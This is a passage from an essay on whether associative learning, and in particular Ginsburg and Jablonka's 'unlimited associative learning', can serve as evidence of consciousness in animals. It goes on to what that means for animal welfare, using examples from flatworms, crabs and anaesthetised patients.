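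Attempts to show learning still sometimes fail. *Failure to classically condition G. dorotocephala and S. mediterranea flatworms* reports on efforts to condition two species of flatworm with both historical and new methods. In one test, the researchers paired dim ultraviolet light with a shock for 18 worms. Learning would have increased the worms' responses to the light with each block of training, but their responses changed by an average of −0.07 per block, with a margin of error from −0.22 to +0.08. That rules out fast learning under those conditions, but not learning with other signals or longer training, which Yerkes would have wanted to know about.

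Even a creature that can learn may not do so reliably. Tasnim, Liu and Jose (2025), in *Associative learning by C. elegans is variable*, exposed hungry roundworms to a smell and then tested whether they avoided it. The same training produced anything from strong avoidance to greater attraction, so a single test could have led to almost any conclusion about the worms. McGivernLab's *Events*, announcing a workshop in Edinburgh in November 2026, describes it as unresolved whether methods designed for animals apply straightforwardly to microorganisms.

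### Unlimited associative learning

If associative learning occurs in anemones and perhaps in single cells, anyone who uses learning as a sign of consciousness has to accept that a great many creatures are conscious or set a stricter criterion. In *Experiencing*, a 2010 paper, the neurobiologist Simona Ginsburg and the evolutionary biologist Eva Jablonka took associative learning as the criterion, but only for animals with a highly interconnected central nervous system. They later replaced this criterion with a particular kind of learning.

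In a passage that the Genetic Literacy Project reprints, they explain that they had looked for a marker among genes, proteins, brain regions and physiological processes. None of these entailed all the characteristics of consciousness. After a year they settled on what they call unlimited associative learning. An animal that has it can do the following:

1. **Learn about combinations.** It can learn that a blue flower with a lemon scent has nectar, even if blue flowers and lemon-scented flowers are usually empty.
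2. **Learn about new things.** The signal can be one that neither the animal nor its ancestors had any reason to care about.
3. **Build on what it has learned.** Once a flower signals nectar, a landmark can come to signal the flower.
4. **Bridge a gap in time.** It can connect a signal with an outcome that follows after the signal has gone.
5. **Change its mind.** If the flower turns out to be bad, it can quickly revise the value it put on it.

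"Unlimited" means that an animal could learn far more associations than it ever will. If it can respond to ten features only one at a time, it has ten possible signals to learn. If it can also learn any combination of them, it has 2¹⁰ − 1, or 1,023, possible signals.

Ginsburg and Jablonka's argument is based on a list of features that many researchers associate with even the simplest consciousness. These features include binding separate features into one perception, making information available across the whole brain, attending to some things and ignoring others, holding on to the recent past, evaluating what happens, and distinguishing oneself from the world. An animal learning about the lemon-scented blue flower has to bind the colour to the scent, and it has to hold that combination in mind to connect it with nectar that comes later. They think that a nervous system capable of all the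 kinds of learning they list would need all these features, working together.

They modelled this on work about the origin of life. Only a living system is likely to have a form of heredity that can transmit an unlimited range of variations, so a biologist who finds such heredity can infer the other features of life. In the same way, unlimited associative learning is supposed to show that the machinery of consciousness is present, though it need not be consciousness itself.

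They surveyed about a hundred years of experiments, which they call vast but very patchy. They found evidence of such learning in most vertebrates, some arthropods (including bees, crickets, cockroaches and Bethe's crabs) and the cephalopods (such as squid and cuttlefish), but none in jellyfish, flatworms or slugs. Box jellyfish can learn to dodge pale bars, but this shows only a small part of the list, so it doesn't overturn the finding. Yerkes would probably have approved of a marker that depends so much on how an animal learns.

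### Whether such learning can be unconscious

One objection is that people learn a good deal unconsciously, so perhaps an animal could do everything on the list without experiencing anything. Some evidence about learning across a gap in time supports Ginsburg and Jablonka. In 1998 Robert Clark and Larry Squire played people a tone that signalled a puff of air to the eye. When the tone continued until the puff, people learned to blink at the tone whether or not they had noticed the connection. When there was a gap of half a second or a second between the tone and the puff, only those who had noticed the connection learned to blink.

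But in 2009 Tristán Bekinschtein and colleagues found that some patients in a vegetative or minimally conscious state could learn across a gap of this kind, while people under general anaesthetic could not. The researchers took this as a sign that the patients might be partly conscious, and those who learned better were also more likely to recover. Someone who doubts the marker could equally say that these patients learned unconsciously. Deciding between the two explanations would require an independent way to tell whether the patients were conscious, and researchers wanted a marker because they didn't have one.

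Ginsburg and Jablonka can reply that their marker is the whole set of abilities, so showing that one ability can be unconscious doesn't refute their claim. This is fair, but it makes the claim very hard to test, because nobody can easily give a person all five tasks while keeping the person unaware of everything in them.

Jonathan Birch more modestly suggests that conscious perception may make certain kinds of learning easier. If so, we should look for animals in which those kinds of learning appear and disappear together with other signs of conscious perception. Even this suggestion needs two assumptions that some philosophers reject. The first is that consciousness is more than a by-product of evolution with little use of its own, since otherwise we should not expect it to make learning easier. The second is that unconscious perception exists, since otherwise there is nothing to compare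 conscious perception with.

I think unlimited associative learning is better evidence than simple association, because it requires more of the abilities that accompany consciousness in people. It is still evidence by analogy with people, so some neuroscientists prefer to use several indicators, as Yerkes did, and judge by how well they agree. Their newer list includes goal-directed behaviour, memory for events and susceptibility to illusions.

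### What follows for how we treat animals

In debates about animal welfare, people who use learning as a marker treat it as evidence of sentience, here the capacity for experiences such as pain or pleasure. They reason that an animal that can suffer has moral status, meaning that it matters for its own sake. They do not usually think that being clever gives an animal this status. Many add that we should take precautions where the evidence of sentience is good but not conclusive.

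In 2021 Birch led a review for the British government of whether crabs, lobsters, octopuses and their relatives are sentient. One of its eight criteria was whether the animal learns to associate harmful stimuli with neutral ones, or learns new ways to avoid harm. Others concerned the animal's nervous system, the effects of painkillers and anaesthetics, and whether it weighs an injury against other things it wants. The reviewers were confident that true crabs met five of the eight. The Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 covers the groups they reviewed.

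Bethe's species had by then done much better at learning to avoid harm than it did in his experiment. In 2013 Barry Magee and Robert Elwood put shore crabs in a bright tank with two dark shelters, one of which gave them a shock. Crabs that got a shock on their second visit were more likely to choose the other shelter on their third. Bethe's crabs went to the darkest corner every time, but hiding there would have kept them safe from almost everything except his octopus. Magee and Elwood's crabs had a second shelter, so they could avoid the shock and still hide.

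An anemone also learns about shocks, so on the learning criterion alone it would have some claim to protection. Someone may accept that, or think that a learned contraction in response to light is weak evidence of suffering unless other signs support it. Either way, learning supports a claim to moral status only to the extent that it is evidence of suffering.

The reverse inference, from failure to learn to absence of feeling, is much weaker. Romanes allowed that an animal that does not learn may still be conscious, though it gives no evidence of it. H.M. learned almost nothing about where the dimes were, and nobody supposes that he felt nothing while he looked for them. Some sedatives stop patients from forming memories while they are still awake enough to groan during a procedure. Pain may also keep an animal still until a wound heals without changing what it does the next time. And a chick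 that dies after its first mouthful of quinine has no chance to learn from it, though the quinine may have tasted as bitter as it does to a chick that survives.
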